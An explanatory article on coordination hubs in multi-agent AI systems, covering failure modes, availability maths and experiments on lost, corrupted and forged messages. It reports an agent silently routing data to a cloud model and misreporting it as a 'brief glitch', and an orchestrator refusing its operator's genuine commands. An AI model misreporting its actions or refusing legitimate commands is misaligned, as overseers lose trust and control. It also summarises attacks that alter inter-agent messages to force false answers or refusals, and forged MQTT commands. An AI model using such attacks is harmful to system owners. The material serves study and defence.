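# Single points of failure and flooding in coordination hubs for AI agents

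## What is a coordination hub for AI agents?

A coordination hub is the component through which AI agents send messages to one another. Depending on the system, it is the program that runs the agents, a message server, or an agent that assigns work to the others. This arrangement is simple to build, but it makes every agent depend on one component and on the channel that runs through it.

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads its instructions and the record of what has happened so far, then writes the next step, such as a web search or a file edit. The program carries out the step, adds the result to the record, and runs the model again. *Survey of LLM Agent Communication with MCP* (Sarkar and Sarkar, 2025) divides an agent into four parts: the model, a memory that keeps information between steps, a way of planning, and tools for acting on other systems.

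Language models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words; 300 tokens of English are a little over 200 words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Instructions, documents, earlier steps and incoming messages all share that space. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats windows of 128,000 to 200,000 tokens as normal for frontier models, though it notes that some developers have reached millions.

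A multi-agent system is a set of agents that work on a common task and exchange messages about it. Builders use several agents to split a job that is too big for one context window, to work in parallel, or to let each agent specialise. Exchanging information effectively is hard. Liu and colleagues divided the data for 30 computing problems among teams of 2 to 100 agents, so that no agent could find the answer alone. On the hardest group of problems, teams of 20 agents running the open model GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 7% of the time, compared with 43.3% for a single agent running the same model with all the data.

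### The path of one message

Suppose one agent is testing a program and needs to tell another that a function fails. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes how an experimental feature of the company's programming assistant handles this. One agent leads the team, the others are its teammates, and each has its own context window.

To send a message, the sender's model calls a messaging tool with the recipient's name and the text. Claude Code, the program that runs the agents, writes the message to the recipient's mailbox file. If the write succeeds, the sender gets a report that the message was sent. If it fails, for example because the disk is full, the sender gets an error and the message is not sent. When Claude Code later reads the mailbox, it checks each entry, removes and reports any that don't fit the message format, and delivers the rest. The recipient's model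 can use the text only once it enters the model's context window. The sender's success report therefore confirms only that the message reached the mailbox, not that the recipient has read or understood it.

Anthropic describes these teammates as communicating directly, and no other agent relays their messages. But in the default mode they all run inside one terminal, and the host (the program that runs or connects the agents) carries every message between them, so their coordination is host-mediated. The "peer-to-peer" messages in the experiments by Liu and colleagues likewise go through a single database. A message described as "direct" is usually addressed to a specific agent, but it may still pass through a shared component.

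A host can also inspect a message before passing it on. In NanoClaw, a program that runs agents in isolated containers, an agent writes its message as a file in a directory. The host looks for new files once a second, uses the directory to identify which group of agents sent the file, and checks whether that group may send to that destination. It then either sends the message or blocks it and logs a warning. Afterwards it deletes the file, or moves it to an errors folder if processing failed. Each container can write only to its own directory, so an agent cannot impersonate a member of another group by putting a false name in the text. NanoClaw's messages go to chat services such as WhatsApp rather than to other agents, but a hub between agents can follow the same steps.

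### Four jobs

A hub can do up to four jobs, and it helps to keep them apart because one system may give them to different components.

A hub's first job is to deliver messages between agents, which Claude Code does through mailboxes. The second is to keep shared state, meaning the facts on which all the agents have to agree. Claude Code keeps a common task list that marks each task as pending, in progress or completed, and it locks the file while an agent claims a task so that two agents cannot both take it. The third job is to assign work. In Claude Code, the team lead creates the tasks and can assign them, but teammates may also pick up the next free task themselves. The last job is to enforce rules. A Claude Code user can attach a small program, called a "hook", that runs whenever an agent tries to create a task or mark one complete and can block the action.

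In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) use a broader definition. Their "coordination layer" is a specification of which agents exist, who may message whom, who has authority over which decision, when agents act, how their outputs combine, when the work stops, and what happens when an agent fails to respond. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov observe that builders commonly leave the last item implicit. Much of this specification takes effect in the hub, whether or not anyone has written it down.

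### Broker and orchestrator

The hub at the centre of a multi-agent system can be a broker or an orchestrator. A broker is ordinary software that receives, stores and forwards messages without interpreting their content. It handles each message according to its address, size or type. An orchestrator is itself a language-model agent that reads what the other agents write and decides which of them does what.

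In the orchestrator design that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tested, a planning agent breaks a question into parts, sends each part to a specialist, and combines the replies into one answer. They distinguish this design from others by how authority is distributed, because two systems can have the same topology (the pattern of who can send messages to whom) and still give the final decision to different agents.

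An orchestrator uses tokens on every report it reads, and the reports accumulate in its context window. It can also misread a detail or leave one out when it summarises. A broker doesn't make these mistakes, but it cannot detect that two agents are solving the same problem.

A hub's label is a poor guide to what kind of hub it is. When a Claude Code teammate finishes a plan in read-only planning mode, it sends an approval request to the team lead. According to Anthropic, the software approves the plan as soon as the request arrives and the lead never reviews it, although the lead appears to be making the decision as an orchestrator would.

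### Host mediation in the Model Context Protocol

The best-known example of a host at the centre comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data (Agentic AI Foundation). The host is the application that a person uses, such as Claude Desktop or the code editors Cursor and Windsurf (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *When MCP Servers Attack*). Each tool or data source sits behind a "server", and for each server the host creates one "client", a connector that communicates only with that server.

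In the Model Context Protocol, a calendar server and an email server cannot communicate directly. To put an appointment into an email, the host must get it from the calendar server and pass it to the email server. The protocol's architecture page calls the host "the container and coordinator". The host grants permissions, enforces security policy, keeps the full conversation history and controls any interaction between servers. The July 2026 version removed sessions, so any copy of a server can answer any request, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. This changes the server side of the connections but not the host's role.

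Tools sit at those outer ends, however, and MCP is not by itself a channel between agents. A tool takes a defined request and returns a result, whereas an agent may plan, ask a question in return, or work on a task for hours. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* recommends MCP for tools and the project's own protocol, Agent2Agent, for agents. It also accepts that an agent could offer one well-defined skill as an MCP tool, in which case a host would in effect carry a request from one agent to another. Sarkar and Sarkar go further and treat MCP as a general layer for communication between agents, which better describes what a builder can construct with the protocol than what the protocol supplies.

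### Kinds of channel

Liu and colleagues gave their teams three kinds of channel, which cover most of what builders use. A direct message goes to the inbox of the one agent the sender names. A broadcast goes to every agent. In these experiments, software collected each round's messages and gave all the agents the same chronological history. With shared files, agents write to a common store and choose which files to read. If two agents write to the same file, the later version replaces the earlier one.

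The channels differ most in how much space they take up in the reader's context window. A direct message takes up space in one agent's context window, while a broadcast from one member of a team of twenty takes up space in the other nineteen. The number of agents that receive a message is its fan-out. A file takes up no space until an agent opens it, but an agent may never open it. Broadcast channels and file stores are both shared channels, where several agents can read what any of them posts.

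None of the three was best for every model. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded in 40.4% of cases with broadcast, 38.9% with direct messages and 31.5% with shared files. GPT-OSS-120B did better with direct messages (20.3%) than with broadcast (14.4%). Liu and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the small gaps are weak evidence of a real difference.

### Why builders choose hubs

The simplest reason to use a hub is that it reduces the number of connections. If each of *n* agents has its own two-way link to every other, the team needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links. A team of 20 agents therefore needs 190 links without a hub, but only 20 if each agent connects just to the hub. Adding another agent takes 20 new links without a hub and one with it. Each link may need an address, a permission and some code that understands the other side, so having fewer links saves work. Sarkar and Sarkar describe the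 same problem between models and tools, where every model once needed custom code for every tool. Connecting 20 applications to 10 tools that way takes 200 connectors, whereas with a common standard, each of the 30 pieces of software needs to support the standard only once.

A hub does not reduce traffic. A message from one agent to another crosses two links instead of one direct link, and every message passes through the hub.

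A second advantage of a hub is that it can keep a single log. NanoClaw records every operation with its type and the group it came from, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov argue that an explicit coordination layer makes each output traceable to a particular agent acting under a particular delegation. However, the log misses any communication that doesn't pass through the hub. For example, two agents that edit the same source code could leave each other notes in it, which wouldn't appear in the hub's message log.

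The hub is also a single place to apply rules or stop the system, but some ways of stopping an agent need its agreement. In Claude Code, the team lead can send a teammate a shutdown request, which the teammate may reject with an explanation. A person can also select the teammate on the screen and press a key, which stops it without its agreement because the program running the agent carries out the stop.

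Hubs can also form without anyone building one. When Liu and colleagues asked twenty agents to find the largest number in their combined data, nearly all the messages went to a single agent, which collected the results, though some prompts had suggested that the agents might pick a coordinator. This pattern was close to ideal for that task. On the hardest tasks, teams in which such a leader emerged did worse than teams without one, which the researchers attributed to the volume of data the leader had to process.

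### A team of twenty

The arithmetic from here on uses one example. Its numbers are invented to keep the sums easy.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Agents on one shared channel | 20 |
| Messages that each agent posts | 1 a minute |
| Length of each message | 300 tokens |
| Recipients of each message | the other 19 agents |
| Messages that the hub can process | 100 a minute |
| Context window of each agent | 200,000 tokens |

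The hub's limit applies to incoming messages, each counted once regardless of how many copies the hub sends. In normal operation, the hub receives 20 messages a minute, a fifth of its limit, and delivers 380 copies. Each agent receives 19 × 300 = 5,700 tokens a minute. These messages would fill an agent's context window in about 35 minutes if the window held nothing else and nobody cleared it.

The agents in this example send each other a lot of messages. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, an agent running DeepSeek-V3.1 accumulated about 8,500 tokens of messages on average over an entire task, and 98,432 at most. An agent in the example receives that average in a minute and a half and that maximum in a little over 17 minutes.

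## When is a hub a single point of failure?

A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone stops a function of the whole system. In *Fetch.ai*, Wooldridge, Bagoly and colleagues (2025) make the usual criticism of hubs, that most frameworks for language-model agents place one coordinator over all the others and its failure can bring down the entire system. Three of the paper's five authors work for Fetch.ai, whose product is a decentralised platform for agents. In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) make a weaker claim, that central orchestration may create single points of failure as the number of agents grows. Whether a hub is a single point of failure depends largely on which function is meant, because a hub does up to four jobs and a team can keep working for a while without some of them.

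### Job by job

AWS's guidance page *Availability* distinguishes hard dependencies from soft ones. An outage of a component directly interrupts a system that has a hard dependency on it, while a system with a soft dependency compensates for the outage. *The Calculus of Service Availability*, an article about practice at Google, calls a hard dependency a "critical dependency." A hub can be a hard dependency for one job and a soft one for another.

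If the hub in the team of twenty stops delivering messages, each agent can still finish its current step. It stops when it needs something from another agent, which may be in ten seconds or in an hour, depending on how the team divided the work. AWS's *AGENTREL04-BP04 Implement resilient control planes for agent coordination* warns that a failed control plane (roughly, the hub) "takes every agent with it". It recommends building agents that complete the work in hand during a short outage instead of failing as soon as they lose the connection. Delivery is then a soft dependency while the agents have independent work, and a hard one after that.

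When a hub holds shared state, whether that state survives an outage matters more than how long the outage lasts. A hub that keeps the task list only in memory can lose the whole list in a one-second restart. The agents then have to work out among themselves who was doing what, a process AWS describes as error-prone and often incomplete.

Locks on shared files can also make an ordinary agent the single point of failure for a document, even when the hub is working normally. *Token Coherence* (2026), which proposes a way to keep agents' copies of shared documents consistent, lists this among its limitations. If an agent crashes while it holds the right to write to a document, no other agent can write to that document for a time.

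Assigning work is often the easiest of a hub's jobs to do without. If the hub fails, agents keep the tasks they already have, and if they can take new ones from a shared list, as in Claude Code, they can keep working through it. But nobody adds tasks or combines the results. If every worker has to wait for the hub's next instruction, the team stops as soon as the current tasks are done.

When a hub enforces rules, whether it is a single point of failure depends on what the system is set to do when it cannot reach the hub's check. A system that fails closed stops every action, so the check is a single point of failure for all the work. A system that fails open lets every action through, so the work continues without protection. *PANDA* (Laws and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) calls a central authority for agents' identities and policies "a bottleneck and a single point of failure". If the check fails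 open, that description applies only to the protection.

### Crash, overload, wrong decision, takeover

A crash stops all the hub's jobs at once. An overloaded hub still runs, but messages arrive faster than it can process them, so its queue grows. At the same rate per agent, the hub in the example would reach its limit with a team of 100.

An orchestrator can fill its context window much sooner than the agents it serves. Suppose each of the twenty agents sends its one message a minute to one other agent, and an orchestrator reads every message before passing it on. The average agent then receives 300 tokens a minute and would take 11 hours to fill its context window. The orchestrator reads 6,000 tokens a minute and fills a window of the same size in 33 minutes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a supervising agent as a "token bottleneck" as well as a single point of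 failure, and recommends the design for small teams of three to five agents.

A hub can also make the wrong decision, even when it responds promptly to every request. This is mainly a problem for orchestrators. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) explains that such errors spread because the agents that receive the sub-tasks generally cannot see the whole task. They are therefore badly placed to notice that the orchestrator divided it wrongly or chose the wrong specialist.

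*Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) analyzes failures in four kinds of task, including research and programming, and attributes the fragility of multi-agent systems primarily to the orchestrator. This makes the orchestrator the obvious part to improve, but it doesn't establish that a team without one would fail less often, because some agent would still have to divide the task.

An attacker who takes over a hub can read, change, drop or invent messages while the system appears healthy. This can do more damage than a crash because the agents keep acting on the messages they receive. Securing each agent separately does not solve this. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that security failures in coordination are a property of how agents interact, not of any single agent. In its example of two agents, evaluating each one alone would show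 only routine tickets and routine refunds.

### How much downtime does the hub cause?

Availability is the share of time a system works. It covers crashes and some overloads, but a hub that makes bad decisions or obeys an attacker still counts as available. A hub with 99.9% availability is down about 8.8 hours a year (0.001 × 8,760 hours), which matches Google's *Availability Table*.

Whether those hours matter depends on the agents. If the job needs the hub and every worker, and they fail independently, the availabilities multiply:

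*A*(system) = *A*(hub) × *A*(worker 1) × … × *A*(worker *n*)

With a hub available 99.9% of the time and five workers each available 99% of the time, the system's availability is 0.999 × 0.99⁵ = 0.950, so it is down for about 18 days a year. A hub that never failed would raise availability only to 95.1%, saving about 8 hours of downtime a year. The workers cause about 98% of the downtime, so improving their reliability first makes more sense.

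The result reverses if any one of three workers can do the job. The job then stops only when all three are down at once, so the group's availability is 1 − (1 − 0.99)³ = 99.9999%, or about 32 seconds of downtime a year. The hub's 8.8 hours then make up nearly all of the total downtime. AWS's *Availability with redundancy* applies the same formula to a component with two spares, and adds that spares increase the complexity of a system, which must detect failures and move the work to a healthy copy.

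Most teams fall between these extremes. If the twenty agents are interchangeable and each is available 99% of the time, the chance that exactly *j* of them are down is C(20, *j*) × 0.01^*j* × 0.99^(20 − *j*), where C(20, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* agents out of twenty. Adding up the cases in which too many are down gives the following:

| Agents the job needs | Yearly downtime from missing agents | Yearly downtime from the hub |
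|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 66.5 days | 8.8 hours |
| Any 19 | 6.2 days | 8.8 hours |
| Any 18 | 8.8 hours | 8.8 hours |
| Any 17 | 22 minutes | 8.8 hours |

The break-even point is two spare agents. With fewer, the agents are the larger problem, and with more, the hub is.

Spare agents help only if the system can use them. Laws and Nita-Rotaru gave ten worker agents questions whose answers required facts from two Wikipedia pages, and made at least one agent crash during every task. Three existing systems completed none of the tasks. One of them, Magentic-One, has a central orchestrator, but another, AgentNet, is decentralised. The researchers' own system, PANDA, replaced the crashed agents and produced an answer every time, though not always a correct one. The test was severe, with a 50% chance of a crash at each step, and the researchers were comparing their own design with its competitors.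 AgentNet's failure still shows that every worker can be a single point of failure in a system without a central hub.

These figures are too optimistic because they assume that components fail independently. According to *The Calculus of Service Availability*, the correlation between failures is never zero in practice, and a dependency that several components share should be counted once. If all three interchangeable workers call the same model service, and that service is available 99.9% of the time, the group can be available at most 99.9% of the time. The hub's share of the downtime then falls from nearly all to about half.

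A yearly percentage also doesn't show how long each outage lasts. The hub's 8.8 hours could be one outage as long as a working day or 526 outages of one minute. Agents with ten minutes of independent work would barely notice the short outages, provided the hub kept its state and the senders kept their undelivered messages.

A hub can also remove dependencies. AWS's *AGENTREL01-BP01 Implement a resilient messaging layer* advises against having agents call one another directly and wait for the reply, because the caller then fails whenever the agent it calls is down. Five agents that are each up 99% of the time, and fail independently, are all up at once only 95.1% of the time. If the sender leaves its message with a broker that stores it durably, only the broker has to be up when the message is sent, and the recipient can read it after recovering. AWS sells such brokers, but the argument is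 sound for work that can wait. A job that needs all five results by a deadline still depends on all five agents.

### When the host carries the messages

Host-mediated coordination passes every message through one program, so that program appears to be a single point of failure. How much risk the mediation adds depends on where the agents run.

Microsoft's framework for multi-agent applications offers both arrangements. In the standalone version, which *Agent Runtime Environments* describes, all the agents run in one process (a single running program). If that process crashes, every agent stops, and direct connections between the agents would not keep any of them running. The availability calculation therefore counts the host once, for running the agents, and not again for carrying their messages. Claude Code's default mode, which runs all the teammates inside one terminal, is similar.

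Mediation adds little crash risk here beyond possible faults in the messaging code, but it increases the other risks. Message queues share memory and processor time with the agents, so a burst of traffic can slow down even an agent outside the conversation. The host must also process text and addresses that any agent may have written, which a compromised agent could use to attack the program that runs all the others. If the attack succeeds, the attacker can alter messages as well as stop agents.

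A hub adds a point of failure when the agents run on separate machines. Microsoft's *Distributed Agent Runtime* describes an experimental version in which a host service connects "worker runtimes", the programs that run the agents, and delivers messages between them. If the host fails, the workers may continue to run, but they can no longer reach one another through it. A host that is available 99.9% of the time therefore adds up to 8.8 hours of interrupted coordination a year. The distributed version has the same programming interface as the single-process version, so a developer can add this dependency without rewriting the agents.

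### A home with one broker

*Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the few measured examples, a working home-automation system with three agents that used different models. The orchestrator ran on a Mac mini, another agent on an Android phone, and the third on a small Intel computer that connected the agents to lights, switches, sensors and a camera.

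All messages between the agents passed through one broker using MQTT, a lightweight protocol common in household devices. A sender publishes a message to a named topic, and the broker forwards it to every program subscribed to that topic. The researchers adopted MQTT from the devices rather than choosing it for its merits as a channel between agents. They call it the "sole coordination plane" because every decision, command, status update and audit record went through it.

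The broker and the orchestrator were separate programs, but they ran on the same Mac mini, so a failure of that computer would have stopped both delivery and work assignment.

The broker carried messages, but nothing in the system kept shared state, so the agents copied whole task descriptions into their messages, and the copies became inconsistent within minutes. The researchers added a shared repository with a version history, and later a fourth kind of agent, a "librarian", to maintain it. This fixed the inconsistency by adding another component that the team relied on.

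To test security, Zhan and colleagues sent four kinds of improper message:

- a command with no sender
- a command with a false sender's name
- a copy of an earlier command
- a message published directly to a safety-critical topic, bypassing the agents' own logic

The broker accepted all four. The default installation had no message signatures, no protection against repeated messages and no list of who could publish to which topic. Any program with a valid login could pose as any agent, so an attacker would not have needed to take over the broker. On average, the change in a device was confirmed about 117 milliseconds after the command was sent, too fast for a person to step in.

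After a series of forged messages, the orchestrator also began to treat all MQTT traffic as potentially hostile and refused genuine commands from its operator, an effect the researchers hadn't planned. A person had to confirm the commands through the chat service Telegram before it would cooperate again. The broker was delivering messages throughout, so a monitor that checked only whether the broker was running would have found nothing wrong. Zhan and colleagues report this as an incident during operation, not as a repeated experiment, so it is unknown how readily other models would react this way.

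An agent took much longer to recover from losing its network than to reconnect to the broker. After the researchers switched off its Wi-Fi, the phone took 35.7 seconds to make its first successful contact over a USB connection. In 50 other trials, they blocked only the connection to the broker. Once they restored it, the phone reconnected in 9.3 milliseconds on average, and almost always in under 20. A faster broker would therefore not have noticeably shortened the 35.7-second outage. An agent in the team of twenty would miss about 11 messages in that time if nothing stored them. The USB route is a developer tool, and the researchers expect an ordinary switch to a mobile network to be quicker.

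In another test, the researchers sent the phone's agent a single message containing 109 KB of sensor data, more than its local model could take in. The agent's software switched to a model in Anthropic's cloud and sent the data there without notifying anyone. The MQTT traffic looked normal and the agent reported only a "brief glitch"; the researchers found the switch by capturing network traffic. Their equipment list shows this agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro, itself a cloud model, so it is unclear how much of its processing was normally local. Even so, the test shows that a hub can cause a failure at the recipient by delivering a message correctly, and that failure may not appear in any of the hub's records.

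This was one small installation with one broker, and the researchers simulated the broker's loss with a firewall instead of crashing it. They found no sign of overload. A rapid burst of 100 messages, each 128 bytes long, caused no queuing delay. After the system grew to five machines, sending a message separately to four recipients took 55 milliseconds, compared with 35 for one. Zhan and colleagues expect separate sending to become a bottleneck above 20 agents, but extending their figures to 19 recipients gives only about 0.15 seconds. A burst of 100 very short messages is a mild test, though, and it measured only the broker. A model that received the same burst would have to take all 100 messages into its context window.

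## What happens to the agents when the hub fails?

Most experiments on this question leave the hub running and disrupt one of its functions. Researchers drop or corrupt messages, give the orchestrator's job to a different model, or alter the messages on their way to one agent. Agents in these experiments usually recover if they can get the missing information elsewhere, but rarely otherwise.

### Lost and damaged messages

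Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, ran teams of agents more than 29,000 times and deliberately damaged messages between them. The 100 tasks came from five areas: online shopping, website administration, a discussion forum, software repair and office work. The researchers built three topologies with AutoGen, a framework for multi-agent systems:

- In the sequential topology, a planner sends a request to a worker. The worker does the task and passes its evidence to a verifier, which passes it to an agent that makes the final decision.
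- The flat topology has the same chain plus one extra path, on which a copy of the worker's evidence goes straight to the deciding agent.
- In the hierarchical topology, a supervisor sends the request to the worker, gets the evidence back, checks it and decides. The supervisor is in effect an orchestrator with one worker.

When a message was damaged, flat teams still succeeded in 53.0% of runs, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones. Having a supervisor doesn't by itself explain the difference, because sequential teams have none and failed about as often as hierarchical ones. In both of those topologies, the worker's evidence has only one way to reach the decision.

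Nearly all of the flat topology's advantage comes from the handover of evidence, where it has a second path. When the handover message was lost, flat teams succeeded 66.5 percentage points more often than sequential teams and 66.6 points more often than hierarchical ones. When the message arrived altered, the gaps were 42.3 and 41.3 points. For faults earlier in the work, the gap was never more than 0.7 points. The second path begins after the worker has produced its evidence, so it can't help if the worker never received the request.

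The size of the headline gap therefore depends on which faults the researchers chose. In the main series, five of the six fault types occurred at the handover, and the gap was about 50 points. In another series, only two of the five did, and the five gaps average about 22 points. In both series, the copy on the extra path was always clean because it left the worker before the point where the researchers inserted the fault.

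An agent can sometimes replace lost information by asking for it again. The table gives success rates for website administration with DeepSeek V4 Flash when one message was lost. It includes only cases where the same team succeeded when there was no fault.

| Topology | Request to worker lost | Tool result lost | Evidence handover lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
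| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

In the administration tasks, the worker consults the website repeatedly, so a run can still succeed after losing a tool result. Of the 110 sequential and hierarchical runs that lost one, 82 received the data in a later message, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 that never received it failed. By the time of the handover, the worker had finished using the website, and no agent went back to it. In the forum, software and office tasks, however, no run that lost a request or a tool result succeeded in any topology.

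Zhou and colleagues then tested two kinds of protection. Delivery measures resent lost messages and ignored duplicates, while evidence checks fetched evidence again if it was incomplete or inconsistent. Of 106 failures, the delivery measures repaired 67.9% and the evidence checks repaired the other 32.1%, with no overlap.

These repairs depended on an undamaged route. In one test with 18 runs per condition, the protections raised the sequential team from no successes to 18 when corruption affected only the first handover. When corruption also affected the recovery messages, the sequential team still failed every time, while the flat team succeeded every time through its extra path. When corruption affected every path, both teams failed in all 18 runs, with or without protection. This condition comes closest to a faulty hub, because a hub carries all the paths. A second route between the same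 agents doesn't help when a hub fails if both routes run through that hub.

### Failures without a warning

A silent failure is one that gives no immediate error signal. Among 8,335 failed runs with complete records, Zhou and colleagues counted 1,722 silent ones, or 20.7%. The share varied greatly with the fault:

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the content missing | 76.2% |
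| Content altered | 26.3% |
| Old message delivered again | 10.0% |
| Request lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence handover lost or too late | 0% |

A waiting program can detect a missing message, but a message with half its evidence missing can still have the right format, so the next agent carries on. In one forum task, the verifier accepted a message that lacked three required fields, and the system reported no problem. The team's final answer matched the expected one, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence was incomplete. Some of the silent failures are therefore correct answers with incomplete evidence, which matter more for an audit than for a user who only wants the answer.

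Silent failures, which give no warning, were almost as common in the flat topology (16.6% of runs) as in the sequential one (17.6%). The flat topology's second path prevented so many visible failures that silent ones made up 51.6% of those that remained, compared with 18.6% of failures in the sequential topology.

Which fault does the most damage depends on the task. In flat teams, altered content ruined 99.6% of shopping runs and missing content ruined 53.0%. For software repairs, the figures were 3.1% and 100%. A hub operator who tests with only one kind of task could easily miss the fault that does the most damage in another.

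Changing the model helped little. In the 1,408 cases that the researchers ran with every model and topology, switching models fixed 0.2% to 4.5% of the failures, while switching to the flat topology fixed 19.3% to 27.0%. Even a more capable model can't use evidence it never receives. The comparison covered only DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models, so it gives little information about how a much stronger model would handle a damaged message.

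The researchers introduced faults only into messages. They did not switch off a hub, and the agents, models and tools kept working. They also left the first message intact, because losing it can prevent the team from starting the job. A crashed hub would lose that message and every later one, so the success rates above are probably higher than a team would achieve if its hub were down for long.

Network faults often do no harm to messages. In 3,600 runs with faults such as lost packets and unstable delays, 36.0% showed no effect on what the agents received. Ordinary network software checks for damaged packets and resends lost ones, but it cannot detect that an agent left out half of its evidence before sending.

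### A bad orchestrator

*Recognize Your Orchestrator* claims that orchestrators cause most failures, based partly on tests of four agent teams modelled on existing systems, with GPT-4o as the orchestrator. The researchers classified the failures by hand and attributed 67.7% to the orchestrator, for planning badly or choosing the wrong agent, and 32.3% to the workers, for misusing their tools. The orchestrator's share was highest, at 79.0%, in a team that retrieved and combined documents.

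Attributing failures this way is partly a matter of judgement. Sometimes the orchestrator noticed a worker's mistake and changed the plan, then lost track of the task and either repeated itself or stopped too early. According to the paper, this raises the orchestrator's apparent share of failures, since a worker's error can be counted as the orchestrator's.

Its main experiment avoids that problem by keeping the same seven workers and changing only the model that orchestrates them. Across 679 tasks, the success rate ranged from 7.4% with DeepSeek-R1 to 44.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. This sixfold difference is better evidence that the orchestrator matters than the hand-labelled failures are. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers generated the tasks by working backwards from known answers, so the range is more informative than either figure.

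When the researchers lowered the reasoning effort of GPT-5, the orchestrator, it used about 69% fewer tokens and its share of correct steps rose from 25.1% to 30.2%. They argue that a model's own reasoning crowds out the workers' reports and the instructions in its context window. The result fits that explanation, but the model could also have been overcomplicating an easy decision about which worker to call next.

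Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *OrchestraBench*, looked at which faults a model can recover from once they are in its input. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a chain of calculations in which each stage uses the result of the one before, and inserted one of five faults. Each fault had 30 runs:

| Fault | Correct final result, arithmetic | Same calculation as a loan approval |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
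| The instruction is ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| A wrong value is in the context | 0% | 0% |
| Two agents' results conflict | 0% | 0% |
| A stage acts too early | 0% | 0% |

When the tool failed, the model did the sum itself. With the last three faults, it had no sign that anything was wrong or no way to tell which value was right, so it passed the error on. Retrying made no difference because the fault was still in the input. Many systems rerun a failed step, but when the hub has sent a bad instruction, that mostly wastes time.

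A further test by Chen and colleagues showed that the model had lacked a trusted value from an earlier stage. When it was given one and allowed to correct anomalies, it recovered from 67% of the faults that did not involve tools. When it was allowed to correct anomalies but had no trusted value, it recovered from 8%, no better than without permission. For Zhou and colleagues' teams, the second path in the flat topology served the same purpose as the trusted value.

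OrchestraBench's core tests used one model working through stages, not a real team. Each stage needed the number from the one before, so errors were bound to spread to some extent. Faults that didn't involve tools corrupted an average of 0.9 later stages in a three-stage chain and 4.7 in a seven-stage chain. The three faults with no recoveries always corrupted every remaining stage.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) traces a similar spread through existing multi-agent frameworks by putting a harmless marker error into the first agent's instructions and counting how many others adopted it. In chains, the share of agents that adopted the error rose one step at a time. An orchestrator is one step away from every worker, so its error could reach all of them in a single round of instructions, or nineteen agents in the team of twenty.

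A hub that assigns work by fixed rules can make bad decisions when the labels it relies on are missing or misleading. In a small test of 26 cases, Chen and colleagues compared methods of choosing how to handle a task. A rule that looked at keywords and labels was right in all 16 cases where the labels were accurate and wrong in all 10 where they were missing or misleading. A language model got all 26 right. A simple program that compared the words of the task description with examples was also right in the 10 cases where the rule failed, so using the description fixed these errors even without a language model.

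### Altered messages

Zhan and colleagues' home-automation broker accepted forged commands, but their test did not measure how often a false message changes a team's final answer. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured this with an attacker who could read and change only the messages sent to one agent. Someone who controls a hub has at least that much access and can choose the most useful target.

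The attacker tried either to make the team produce a particular false result or to make it refuse the task. The agents ran on GPT-4o in teams of three to six. In the main tests, the attack succeeded more than 40% of the time in every topology, on every kind of question and with both frameworks. These are the results for multiple-choice biology questions in AutoGen:

| Topology | Particular false answer | Refusal |
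|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.1% | 96.3% |
| Tree | 40.7% | 93.7% |
| Every agent connected to every other | 43.9% | 94.9% |
| Random connections | 51.5% | 89.2% |

The chain was generally the most vulnerable because everything after the attacked agent depends on its output. Discussion among the agents gave some protection against a visibly wrong answer but almost none against a refusal.

The attacked agent's position mattered as much as the topology. In the tree, pairs of agents discuss a question and report to a "parent", and the two parents decide the answer. Altering the messages to a parent instead of to one of the agents below it raised the false-answer attack's success rate from 40.7% to 67.4%. In the fully connected team, moving the attack from the second speaker to the last raised the rate from 43.9% to 95.3%. The closer an agent is to the final decision, the fewer chances the others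 have to object, and an orchestrator that combines the replies itself is the closest of all.

Tight limits on what each role may produce seemed to help. Attacks on MetaGPT, which imitates a software company with a chain of specialised agents, succeeded at least 75.7% of the time, whichever role the attacker chose. ChatDev is a similar system that fixes the goal and output of each phase. Attacks that altered messages to its "chief executive" or "chief product officer" never succeeded, but attacks on the two roles that helped write the code succeeded 45.4% to 69.3% of the time.

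### Faulty workers

A central agent can be a liability, but it can also read the workers' results before they go into the final answer, which gives it a chance to catch their mistakes. Work from 2024 by Huang and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, examines how network structure affects resilience to malicious agents.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team design, using honest but fallible agents and matching the computing budget between teams and single agents. In the independent teams, each agent worked alone and a final step joined the answers without comparing them. In the centralised teams, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked the results. The table shows the change in success relative to a single agent, so +80.8% on finance means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% of tasks.

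| Tasks | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | −11% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70.0% | −50.3% |

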